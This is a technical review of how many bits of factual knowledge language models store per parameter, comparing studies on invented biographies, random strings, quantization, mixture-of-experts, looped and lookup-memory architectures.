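A model may fail to recall a fact because it needs more exposures or because it has no room, and its score alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose a model with 10 million parameters trains on biographies of 270,000 people, which contain about 15 million bits. After 100 exposures to each fact, it would hold about 10 million bits, or two thirds. A second model of the same size, trained on 540,000 people with 1000 exposures, would hold about 20 million of 30 million bits, also two thirds. More training would let the first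 model learn nearly everything, because its data contains only 1.5 bits per parameter, but it would help the second model little, because that model has little room left.

Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 128,000 invented people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the others. The model learned these 8,000 well, but after roughly 11 biographies of each of the other people, it got only about half of their attributes right. Because the facts were invented, their information content can be calculated. It was less than 0.2 bits per parameter for all the attributes together, so the model should have had room for the rest. Further training on the less common people confirmed this. It raised their accuracy to nearly 70%, without the rapid losses that training on entirely new people caused.

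For real facts, whose information content is unknown, the best test of whether a model is full is to train it for much longer on the same mixture. If recall keeps rising, the model was undertrained. Lu and colleagues did this with 10% more facts than their estimated limit, C*, and recall still had not reached 95% after 3000 passes. This is good evidence that the model was full, at least for the optimizer and settings they used. A flat curve at the end of an ordinary run is weaker evidence because the learning rate is often very small by then, so the longer test should be a new run with its own learning-rate schedule.

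Using a larger model is a less reliable test of whether the smaller one was full. Lu and colleagues found that capacity grew with model size even after 50 passes, when the models were far from saturated, so a larger model may recall more even if the smaller one still had room.

Forgetting doesn't prove that a model is full either. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training their standard model on new people only, its recall of the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, although their attributes took up less than 0.1 bit per parameter. To find out whether new facts displace old ones for lack of room, researchers would have to train on both together until further exposures no longer help.

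## Do architecture and quantization change the capacity?

Almost every network design that Allen-Zhu and Li tested stores about two bits per parameter if the training data repeats each fact enough times. The designs differ mainly in how quickly they reach that capacity. The precision of the parameters can matter more than the design. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 causes no measurable loss. Rounding a trained model's parameters to 4 bits loses more than half of its knowledge, although a model trained with 4-bit parameters from the start retains much more.

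### GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral

Allen-Zhu and Li ran their main capacity experiments with the GPT-2 architecture and repeated them with the architectures of LLaMA and Mistral, two families of open models from 2023. All three are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. For vectors of d numbers, a GPT-2 layer has about 4d² parameters in its attention part and 8d² in its MLP.

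LLaMA and Mistral differ from GPT-2 in several ways:

- They use a gated MLP, which multiplies two sets of numbers together.
- They have separate matrices for reading tokens in and for predicting the next token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, an arrangement known as tying the weights.
- They split text into tokens differently.
- They use a slightly different activation function and a simpler form of normalization.
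- Mistral also has a larger MLP, with 10.5d² parameters, and a smaller attention part.

After 1000 exposures to each fact, these differences had little effect on capacity. LLaMA and Mistral models with fewer than about 10 million parameters stored slightly less than GPT-2 models of the same size, and tying LLaMA's input and output token matrices removed most of the difference. Token matrices make up much of the parameter count in such small models, so a separate output matrix adds many parameters but probably little capacity for facts.

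Allen-Zhu and Li also cut GPT-2's MLPs to a quarter of their size, and then removed them. Both versions still stored about two bits per parameter. The model without MLPs stores less in total because it has lost two thirds of the parameters in its layers.

### Why gated MLPs learn facts more slowly

After only 100 exposures, the architecture made more difference. LLaMA and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times fewer bits per parameter than GPT-2, or as few as about 0.8 bits for every bit GPT-2 stored, even in large models and with the best of three learning rates.

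To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li made LLaMA more like GPT-2 one component at a time. They first tied the weights, then replaced the gated MLP with a standard one, which brought the larger models up to GPT-2's level. The smallest models also needed GPT-2's tokenizer, which can treat a birth year as one token instead of four. Changing the activation function or the normalization had no noticeable effect.

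A standard MLP computes

V σ(W x)

x is the token's vector, and W and V are matrices of parameters. W turns x into a longer list of numbers, the activation function σ pushes the negative ones close to zero, and V turns the result back into a vector of the original length. A gated MLP computes

V (σ(W₁ x) · (W₂ x))

A gated MLP makes two lists from the same vector and multiplies them entry by entry. If the first list is (0, 2) after the activation function and the second is (5, 3), the output matrix V receives (0, 6). Each entry in the first list can scale or switch off the matching entry in the second. Because this takes three matrices instead of two, LLaMA uses shorter lists, with about 2.7d entries instead of 4d, to keep the MLP at 8d² parameters.

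Allen-Zhu and Li found gated MLPs less stable to train. LLaMA and Mistral models with fewer than 100 million parameters sometimes failed to train at all in fp16, a common 16-bit format, so the researchers switched to bf16, which covers a wider range of values. GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters trained in fp16 without this problem. The multiplication may be responsible, since the right adjustment to W₁ depends on the current values of W₂, and vice versa. The difference in capacity disappears with more exposures, so the gated MLP seems to affect how fast a model learns facts.

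This could matter for moderately rare facts in real training data. Developers adopted gated MLPs because they improve benchmark scores slightly, by about 1% in the work by Noam Shazeer that Allen-Zhu and Li cite. An average over many tasks could rise even if the model stored fewer rare facts.

The disadvantage may also be avoidable. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series repeats the test at 100 exposures and reports that Canon layers restore capacity without extra tuning. Canon layers are small added components that mix each token's vector with those of the tokens just before it.

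### Which parts of a transformer can hold facts?

The models without MLPs store the same two bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. Many researchers think a transformer stores its facts in the MLPs. In this view, an MLP takes a vector representing a subject, such as France, and returns one representing the answer, such as Paris.

These results don't show that attention layers store most of the knowledge in an ordinary model, where training can use both attention and MLP layers. MLPs also seem to make facts easier to learn. At 100 exposures, removing them lowered the capacity ratio by a factor of more than 1.5, while cutting them to a quarter of their size had almost no effect.

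Allen-Zhu and Li also briefly describe removing the last layer of a model filled nearly to capacity and measuring how much knowledge remained. If each of 12 layers held a separate twelfth of the facts, removing one would leave about 92%. Much less remained, and they suggest that a fact is spread over several layers and can't be recalled without all of them. But the missing layer may instead have performed a step the model needs to read out facts stored elsewhere.

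Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, instead calculated the parameters of an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts. They represent each subject and each answer as a vector. The MLP stores a fact if its output for the subject matches the right answer's vector better than any other answer's vector. By the usual counting argument, the number of parameters needed to store F facts with V possible answers grows at least as fast as F × log V.

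For some sets of vectors, the construction grows at exactly this rate. It needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues. The required MLP size also depended on how easily the answer vectors could be told apart. A measure of this separation predicted the required size with an R² above 97%, both for the constructed MLPs and for MLPs trained on the facts.

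Dugan and colleagues also put their MLPs inside one-layer transformers. When they swapped one MLP for another that stored different facts, the transformer accurately gave the new answers, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. So in this small model, the facts were stored in the MLP. However, the researchers found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP can hold and how well the rest of the transformer can use them. This may be one reason trained models stay well below the theoretical limit.

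### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects one or a few of them for each token. Developers use this architecture because it lets a model have a very large number of parameters without using them all for every token. The idle parameters may or may not store facts efficiently.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version of GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer. A standard MLP expands the token's vector from d numbers to 4d and back, but each expert keeps it at d throughout and so needs only 2d² parameters. With one expert selected per token, the count for each layer is:

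| Part of the layer | Parameters in total | Parameters used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4d² | 4d² |
| Experts | 32 × 2d² = 64d² | 2d² |
| Whole layer | 68d² | 6d² |

The layer has about 11.3 times (68/6) as many parameters as it uses for any one token. The number of bits per total parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1000 exposures and 1.5 after 100. It would have fallen by a factor of about 11.3 if only the parameters in use counted towards capacity.

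A 1.3-fold loss from two bits per parameter leaves about 1.5 bits, counting all of the model's parameters. Dividing the same knowledge by only the parameters used for each token gives about 17 bits each, more than a 16-bit number can hold. The model must therefore store many of its facts in experts that most tokens don't use. It holds nearly nine times as much knowledge (11.3 ÷ 1.3) as an ordinary model that uses the same number of parameters per token.

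A mixture of experts therefore slightly lowers the bits per parameter but greatly reduces the computation needed to run the model. It doesn't save memory, because all the experts have to remain available. At 100 exposures, routing each token to two experts instead of one made little difference, though it helped some deep models slightly.

Developers often find that mixture-of-experts models perform worse than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a lack of storage isn't the reason. Their conclusion seems broadly right for common facts, but a 1.5-fold loss of capacity at 100 exposures could still matter on tests of rarer facts.

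### Rounding the parameters after training

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each parameter with fewer bits. An 8-bit number (int8) can take 256 values and a 4-bit number (int4) only 16. The software usually divides the parameters into groups, chooses a scale for each group, and replaces each parameter with one of the values allowed on that scale.

The simplest method is to round each parameter to the nearest permitted value, but the small errors can add up. Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ, which is designed to offset these errors. It rounds the parameters of a matrix in sequence and, after each step, adjusts the ones not yet rounded so that the matrix still gives nearly the same output on a sample of text. They used 1,000 of the invented biographies as the sample and did not train the model further.

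Rounding to int8 had no measurable effect, even on models filled to their capacity of two bits per parameter. Rounding to int4 reduced the peak capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. In the abstract dataset, the loss was greater when values were long or came from a large set.

Dividing the knowledge by the storage gives a measure of how efficiently a model uses computer memory:

| Storage per parameter | Knowledge per parameter | Knowledge per stored bit | Knowledge in one gigabyte |
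|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 bits | 2/16 = 0.125 | 1.0 billion bits |
| 8 bits (int8) | 2 bits | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2.0 billion bits |
| 4 bits (int4, GPTQ) | 0.7 bits | 0.7/4 = 0.175 | 1.4 billion bits |

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to int8 doubles the amount of knowledge that fits in a given amount of memory, because each parameter still stores the same number of bits of knowledge. Quantizing to int4 with GPTQ loses enough facts that the model stores less knowledge per unit of memory than at int8, though still more than at 16 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* found that training at 32 bits instead of 16 increased capacity only slightly.

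A 4-bit model may be able to store more than 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, since the counting argument allows up to four. GPTQ starts from one trained 16-bit model and looks for a 4-bit version that behaves similarly, so it would not find a very different 4-bit setting of the parameters, even if that setting stored all the same facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantization during training, which they did not test.

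### Training at low precision

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested this with quantization-aware training. The model makes its predictions with rounded parameters throughout training, while the software keeps a more precise copy of each. Training adjusts the precise copies, and small adjustments accumulate until the rounded parameter moves to its next permitted value. Training can therefore find values that work despite the rounding.

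The GPT-2-style models had about 2 to 47 million parameters and were trained on invented biographies, with 1000 exposures to each person. The data contained 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than the models could be expected to hold. The lowest precision was ternary, in which each parameter is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale and so can hold at most log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In all the low-precision models, the embedding table and the output layer used 4 bits per parameter.

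The table gives the bits of knowledge per parameter for the models with 27 million parameters. The standard schedule lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. The other schedule keeps the rate at its peak for 90% of training, then lowers it.

| Precision | Rounded after training (GPTQ) | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, late cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
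| 16-bit | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| int8 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| int4 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| int3 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

With the late cooldown, the int4 model holds about 0.31 bits of knowledge per stored bit, compared with about 0.21 for the int8 model in the same experiment and 0.25 for Allen-Zhu and Li's int8 models. A gigabyte of such 4-bit parameters would hold about 2.5 billion bits of knowledge. Training at 4 bits lowers the knowledge per parameter by about a quarter compared with 16 bits, but each parameter takes up only a quarter of the memory, so the same amount of memory holds more knowledge.

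Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured 0.14 bits per parameter with GPTQ at int4, far below Allen-Zhu and Li's 0.7. Two other rounding methods and plain rounding to the nearest value gave similar results, from 0.12 to 0.17. Allen-Zhu and Li reported a peak over many models and datasets, while Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded models that had trained on more facts than they could hold, and used their own implementation of GPTQ. It's unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. The loss from rounding to 4 bits varies too much between experiments to treat 0.7 as a constant.

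### Did the ternary models lose their facts?

The ternary result under the standard schedule is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because measured capacity first rose to about 0.34 bits per parameter and then collapsed, usually to between 0.12 and 0.16. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that the drop happened when the learning rate stayed too long in an intermediate range.

Almost the entire collapse came from the month of birth, which the ternary models never learned. A model that gives all 12 months equal probability has a loss of 2.5 nats on the month, but one collapsed model had a loss of 7.2 because it had come to assign very high probability to wrong months. Across 1.12 million people, this difference lowers the measured capacity by about 0.28 bits per parameter, enough to explain the whole fall from 0.34 to that model's final 0.12. Its predictions of the other attributes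 were about as good as before.

Removing the month from the biographies, or making the month predictable from the person's first name, prevented the collapse. A second estimate of capacity, based on how much better the model compresses biographies it has seen than new ones, showed no collapse at this size. Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore leave open how much knowledge the models really lost. Confident mistakes lower the standard bit count, so a model can appear to lose facts that it can still recall.

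The late cooldown avoids this problem and gives a more reliable estimate, about 0.4 bits per parameter. At three model sizes, ternary models trained this way had 24% to 26% of the capacity of a 16-bit model. Starting from a trained 16-bit model didn't help. The model lost about 90% of its knowledge within 25 exposures of ternary training and ended at about the same level as models that had been ternary from the start. Paudel and Sheshappanavar don't explain the remaining gap, and their largest model had fewer than 50 million parameters.

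Results for larger ternary models are mixed. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes converting Qwen3.5-0.8B (752 million parameters) to ternary parameters with 72.4 million tokens of further training. A simple classifier reading the original model's final layer correctly answered 43.76% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. With the ternary model, accuracy was 26.19%, barely above chance. Because the further training was very short, it is unclear how much of the drop came from ternary parameters and how much from incomplete retraining.

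*MiniCPM4* (2025) reports much better results. Its ternary model with 0.5 billion parameters beat the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B on MMLU and other knowledge tests. However, the developers made this comparison themselves, the models had different training data, and the scores don't show how many bits either model holds. A ternary model might store less per parameter and still do well on an exam if its training concentrated on the material the exam covers.

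### Looped models

Looped models run the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters, so they offer a direct test of which one capacity depends on. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* found in its biography test that looping did not increase the number of bits stored, which suggests that capacity depends on parameters.

Looping did help models combine what they knew. In one test from the same work, models had to give the result of a nested calculation modulo 23 without writing out intermediate steps. With up to 10 operations, an ordinary two-layer model got 21.5% right, while one that looped its two layers six times got 98.1%. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers, which does as much computation as the looped model but has six times as many layers to store, got 93.6%. With up to 24 operations, the looped model got 78.0% and the 12-layer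 model got 34.8%.

Developers may therefore use looping to make a model smaller at the same depth. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that are all 20 layers deep. In the looped models, two layers at each end run once, and the block between them runs two, four or eight times. These models have about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters as the ordinary model, respectively. If they also store two bits per parameter, the number of facts they can hold falls in about the same proportion, however well they reason.

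Looping also affects when a fact becomes available. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained models on biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people. Each model had an 11-layer block that ran four or eight times. After each loop, they used a small trained decoder to predict the person's attributes from the model's internal state. They calculated how many bits could be read at that point from the decoder's loss.

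The final amount of readable information was almost the same in every case, about 94.5% to 97.5% of the information in the attributes, but it took longer to appear when the model had to remember more people. In the eight-loop models, the readable information reached 95% of its final level after 48% of the loops for 20,000 people, 69% for 50,000 and 84% for 100,000. Stopping the loops early to save time would therefore make more facts unreadable in a model that had memorized more people, even though the parameters still contained them.

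This delay arose because training rewarded correct predictions only after the last loop. When Massoli and colleagues trained the models to predict correctly after every loop, with a separate output layer for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. Looping changes how much computation recall takes and when the information becomes readable, but there is no sign that it changes how much a parameter can store.

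### Lookup memories

A lookup memory gives a model a large table of learned vectors and a way to find the relevant ones using little computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called Engram, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

At each token, Engram takes the last few tokens and applies a hash function, a fixed formula that converts them into a row number in the table. There are too many token sequences for each to have its own row, so some have to share. Engram uses several hash functions, so two sequences are unlikely to share all their rows. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the model's current state and shrinks the vector towards zero if the two don't fit. This helps when a phrase has several meanings or when the row is used mainly for a different phrase.

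The model reads only a fixed number of rows per token, so a larger table adds parameters without adding computation. The text alone determines which rows the model reads, so the computer can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory instead of scarce memory on the AI chip. Cheng and colleagues report that a table with 100 billion parameters, kept in ordinary memory, slowed the model by less than 3%.

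To test whether a table is also a better use of parameters, they compared models with the same total size and the same computation per token. They started with a mixture of experts that had about 9.9 billion parameters and used about one billion per token, then moved some of the rest from the experts to a table. Moving about a fifth of them worked best, lowering the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109 nats per token. Moving too many made the model worse, because the table can't replace the experts' computation.

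In a larger comparison, at 27 billion parameters, the model with a table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, 4.0 points higher on a Chinese counterpart, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the table freeing up several early layers, which an ordinary transformer uses to recognise common names and phrases.

The higher knowledge scores therefore don't prove that the model stores more facts per parameter. It may be making better use of facts it would have stored anyway. The drop in loss is only 0.0139 nats, or 0.02 bits, per token, and better prediction of stock phrases could explain it as easily as more stored facts.

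*Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) lists many related designs, including tables with 4-bit entries and large memories that the model searches with learned keys. It also includes a multiple-choice fact quiz in Polish on subjects such as capitals, rivers and authors. A quiz can show whether a table helps a model answer, but not how many bits of knowledge the table adds. Measuring the bits would require a test such as the invented biographies, and counting every row of the table as part of the model.

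## Why does another experiment find 3.6 bits per parameter?

In May 2025, John Morris, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues published *How much do language models memorize?*, which puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper reappeared at the ICML conference in 2026 with the same figure, under the title *How much can language models memorize?*. Morris and colleagues trained their models on random strings instead of facts, and they counted every token. Their experiment therefore didn't measure the same thing as Allen-Zhu and Li's, although Li describes 3.6 as a refinement of the two bits found there.

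### Memorization and generalization

Morris and colleagues wanted to know how much a model retains about the particular texts in its training data. A high probability for a text doesn't show that the model remembers the text from training, because a model that has learned arithmetic will give a high probability to the correct answer to a sum that never appeared there.

They therefore divide what a model has learned into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that produces the data, such as the rules of arithmetic or English grammar. Unintended memorization is information about the particular training samples beyond what knowing that process would give.

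The definition uses a reference model that represents the true distribution of the data. We encode a sample x with the help of the reference model alone, then encode it again with both the reference model and the trained model available. The saving is the unintended memorization:

H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, trained model)

H is the length in bits of the shortest possible description of x, given whatever comes after the bar. If a passage takes 200 bits to describe given the reference model, and 150 bits given both the reference model and the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits about it.

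Nobody can compute the shortest possible description, so Morris and colleagues estimate it as −log2 p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the passage. When both models are available, the encoder uses whichever gives the passage the higher probability. The estimate is therefore

max(0, log2 p_trained(x) − log2 p_reference(x))

If the trained model needs 210 bits for the passage and the reference model needs 200, the encoder uses the reference model and the measured memorization is zero. This may miss some memorized information, because a better encoder could combine the two models and use fewer bits than either alone.

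### Strings with nothing to generalize

The true distribution of ordinary text is unknown, so any reference model only approximates it. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains log2 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits.

The true distribution is now known, and it gives every string the same probability. No string contains information about any other, so there is no general pattern to learn. If a trained model can encode a 704-bit string in 300 bits, it must have stored the other 404 during training. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) checked this when they repeated the experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* For 1,024 random strings outside the training data, they never measured more than 0.25 memorized bits per string.

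Morris and colleagues used the GPT-2 architecture with one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained each model for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step, and repeated this with larger and larger datasets. A model trained on few strings memorized nearly all of them, so the number of memorized bits at first grew with the dataset. It then levelled off at a maximum, which is the model's capacity.

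At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can hold about 3.6 million bits, enough for 5,100 strings. If it trains on 10,200 strings, it still holds about 3.6 million bits, which is half of the information in the data.

The average capacity depended slightly on the number format used in training:

| Format | Storage per parameter | Mean capacity per parameter | Share of storage used |
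|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 bits | 3.51 bits | 22% |
| float32 | 32 bits | 3.83 bits | 12% |

Individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 is the slope, 3.64 before rounding, of a line fitted to the capacities of the bfloat16 models.

Doubling the number of bits used for each parameter increased capacity by only 9%. Rounding a model after training shows whether it needs the extra digits, but these models had them throughout training and still stored little more information. Something other than the number format must limit how much they store.

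### Real text and double descent

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with short passages of web text. They removed duplicates and used a stronger model as the reference.

With text, total memorization fell as the dataset grew beyond the model's capacity, whereas with random strings it stays level once a model is full. It fell partly because the model could now lower its loss by learning patterns that many passages share, and partly because of how memorization is counted. The reference model is stronger than the trained model, so once the trained model no longer stores a passage in detail, the reference model usually predicts it better and the count for that passage drops to zero.

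The change also appeared in the test loss, which measures how well a model predicts passages it has not trained on. As the amount of training data grows, this loss sometimes falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak tends to come where the model has just enough capacity to fit its training data. At that point, few parameter settings reproduce all the samples, and the one training finds may predict new data badly.

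In these experiments, the second fall began when the dataset started to exceed the capacity measured with random strings. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing leads to generalization. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The timing is also less exact than the result for random strings, because the number of bits in real text depends on the model used to measure it.

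### Is this grokking?

The paper's abstract says that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity is full. The word normally describes a single model that first gets its training examples right, but gets new examples right only after much more training on the same data. Morris and colleagues instead compared separate models trained on datasets of different sizes.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied grokking in the usual sense. They trained small transformers on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number and tested them on the other half. To estimate capacity, they adapted Morris and colleagues' method to problems with random answers.

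Grokking requires enough capacity to memorize the training examples before learning the rule, but models with estimated capacities well above what the data required still learned the rule without delay. Grokking appeared consistently only in larger models, at around the size where memorizing an equal amount of random data became faster than learning division.

Almost the reverse happens in *How much do language models memorize?*, where the model begins to generalize because it has run out of capacity to memorize. "Double descent" is a better term for that result.

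### Membership inference

Morris and colleagues also used capacity to predict how well membership inference works, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Their attack used the model's loss, which tends to be lower on texts it has trained on.

The paper fits an S-shaped curve that relates the attack's F1 score, a combined measure of missed texts and false alarms, to the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. The score is close to 1 when the dataset is small and approaches 0.5, the level of guessing, as the dataset grows. The printed formula divides capacity by dataset size, which reverses these limits, so the correct ratio must be dataset size divided by capacity. Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters roughly followed the curve.

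Today's large models train on so much text that the curve predicts a score of about 0.5 for them. This prediction applies to this attack on an average text. A model may still remember an unusual or often repeated text well enough for an attacker to recognise it.

### Differences that don't explain the gap

Model size is unlikely to explain why one experiment finds two bits and the other 3.6. Both include models with 1 million to 20 million parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li's evidence for a ceiling of 2.3 bits comes from models in about this range. The number format doesn't explain the difference either, since both experiments used 16-bit precision in training.

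The two studies also count the embedding table's parameters in nearly the same way. The smallest model in *How much do language models memorize?* has one layer, vectors of 32 numbers and about 80,000 parameters. Its embedding table has 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 parameters, so the total must include them. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out only the vectors for tokens that never occur in their data. Including those would lower their figure and widen the gap.

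In other experiments, this choice can change the result greatly. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on random facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, each with its own token. The model received the first two tokens and had to produce the third. The smallest one-layer model that learned a full set of 49,920 facts stored 152 bits per parameter when counting only parameters outside the embedding table, and 2.18 when counting all parameters. A 16-bit parameter can't store 152 bits, so much of the information must be in the embedding table.

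Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all six datasets with at least 1,560 facts. In another experiment, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, and the capacity works out at about 2.2 bits per parameter from the model sizes they report. With 96 entities and 96 relations, only about a quarter of the parameters were in the table, and the same calculation gives about 1.8. The capacity therefore stays near two bits per parameter even when most of the parameters are outside the embedding table.

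### Training length explains some of it

Morris and colleagues trained for much longer, relative to the size of their datasets, than Allen-Zhu and Li, who stopped at 1000 exposures. Morris and colleagues used a million steps of 2,048 strings, which makes about two billion presentations. A 20-million-parameter model reaches its capacity at about 100,000 strings, so training would present each string about 20,000 times. For a 1-million-parameter model at capacity, the figure would be about 400,000.

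Longer training raises the figure for random strings. Tan, Du and Feng mainly studied LoRA adapters, but for comparison they also trained a full model on random strings. It had 2.2 million parameters and had already been trained on Wikipedia text. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, each doubling of the number of steps added a few percent.

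Song and Ye found a similar effect with random answers. The number of passes a model needed to memorize a dataset was about

12 × e^(11.1 × f)

where f is the dataset's information divided by the model's estimated capacity. A dataset that takes up 2% of the capacity needs about 15 passes, while one that takes up half needs around 3,000. Filling the last part of a model's capacity may therefore take far more training than a typical experiment allows.

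But training length can't explain the whole gap. Tan, Du and Feng's datasets contained at least seven bits per parameter, or more than 20,000 strings for the full model. Each step used 512 strings, so after 16,000 steps each string had appeared at most about 400 times. By then the model already stored 3.04 bits per parameter, well above Allen-Zhu and Li's ceiling of 2.3.

The results for facts are consistent with this. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched extensively for good training settings, yet their models stored only about 2.2 bits per parameter. Comparing this with 3.6 isn't entirely fair, because Basareh and colleagues required the model to get every fact right, whereas Morris and colleagues took the largest total over all dataset sizes, which also counts partly memorized strings. Allen-Zhu and Li also give credit for partial knowledge. Their models learned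 nearly everything at 1.8 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. If Basareh and colleagues' models behaved similarly, no longer requiring every fact to be right would raise their figure by perhaps a quarter, to about 2.8, still well short of 3.6.

| Study | Training data | Tokens counted | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Names and values | 1000 | 2 to 2.3 |
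| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-token facts | Last token | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Tan, Du and Feng, short run | Random strings | All | Under 400 | 3.0 |
| Tan, Du and Feng, long run | Random strings | All | Up to about 6,000 | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | All | About 20,000 or more | 3.5 to 3.8 |

### Do the uncounted words take up the missing space?

Allen-Zhu and Li's count leaves out the words between the names and values. These words need very little storage in the main dataset because its biographies use only 300 sentence templates in total. Even at 100 bits each, the templates would take 30,000 bits, compared with 55 million for the facts about a million people.

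In the dataset with one fixed biography per person, a model can also memorize which templates each biography uses and in what order. There are 11 trillion possibilities, so this takes 43 bits per person, on top of the 55 bits for the facts. Counting only the facts, the peak for this dataset was only slightly below two bits per parameter. If those models also memorized all the wording, they stored about 3.5 bits per parameter.

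That would bring the two experiments very close, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because Allen-Zhu and Li don't say how much capacity the wording took up. If the models could store only two bits per parameter in total, memorizing the wording would have left room for far fewer facts, but the drop was small. So either the models memorized little of the wording or they could store more than two bits per parameter. The loss on the template words would show which.

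Allen-Zhu and Li's abstract dataset is evidence against the second possibility. In that dataset, the value of a person's attribute can be a series of up to 50 randomly chosen pieces, much like Morris and colleagues' strings. The sentences all use one fixed template, so the count leaves out almost nothing except the order of the sentences. The peak was still about two bits per parameter.

### Is a fact harder to store than a string?

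The remaining explanation is that facts need more parameters per bit because a model has to retrieve them more flexibly. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, a given token always appears at the same position and follows the same earlier tokens, so the model can recognise a string from its first few tokens and continue it. Allen-Zhu and Li join biographies together, so the same birthday can appear anywhere, after text about other people. In the main and abstract datasets, the order of the sentences also changes. The model has to find the right name and attribute and ignore everything else, which may take up some of its parameters.

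This explanation is plausible but untested. It also doesn't fit easily with Basareh and colleagues' experiment, in which every fact has the same simple form and there is no irrelevant text to ignore. The difference may arise because their model can use only two tokens to identify each answer, whereas a model that recites a string can use everything that came before. Random data doesn't guarantee a high figure, since Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter with random answers to four-token problems.

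No published study seems to have trained the same models, for the same number of exposures, on both random strings and invented biographies. Paudel and Sheshappanavar came closest when they checked the usual bit count against their compression-based estimate, but both estimates used biographies, so the comparison can't show whether random strings are easier to store.

Until someone makes that comparison, the two ends of the "2 to 4 bits" range that Li draws from the two studies are best treated as estimates of different quantities. Two bits per parameter is the better estimate of how many facts a model can learn from varied text, while 3.6 is more useful for judging how much of its training data a model could reproduce word for word. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would store about 25 billion bits, but it couldn't necessarily answer questions about 25 billion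 bits of facts.

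## Does capacity grow in proportion to the number of parameters?

The rule of two bits per parameter is useful only if it holds at every model size, so that doubling the parameters doubles the capacity. Most of the evidence suggests that it does. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar ratios in models of very different sizes, and Lu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of facts their models could memorise. In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues reported that capacity grows exponentially with a transformer's width, but their measurements agree with the two-bit rule once the parameter count includes the embedding table.

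### The smallest model that recalls every fact

A transformer's width, d, is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network. A wider model has larger matrices in every layer and longer rows in its embedding table.

Basareh and colleagues built datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, using three relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities. For each entity and relation, a program picked the answer at random from the same list of entities. For each dataset, they looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could recall every fact.

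A badly trained model may fail to store a dataset even if it has enough room, so the training was unusually thorough. Every step used the whole dataset, so one step was one exposure, and a run could last up to 40,000 steps after a short warm-up. For each dataset, an automatic search tried 120 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, how it falls during training, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Each combination ran with three random seeds.

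The required width rose from an average of 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. A dataset about 1,100 times as large therefore needed less than six times the width. The best fit was

d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. For large datasets, doubling the number of facts adds only about two to the width.

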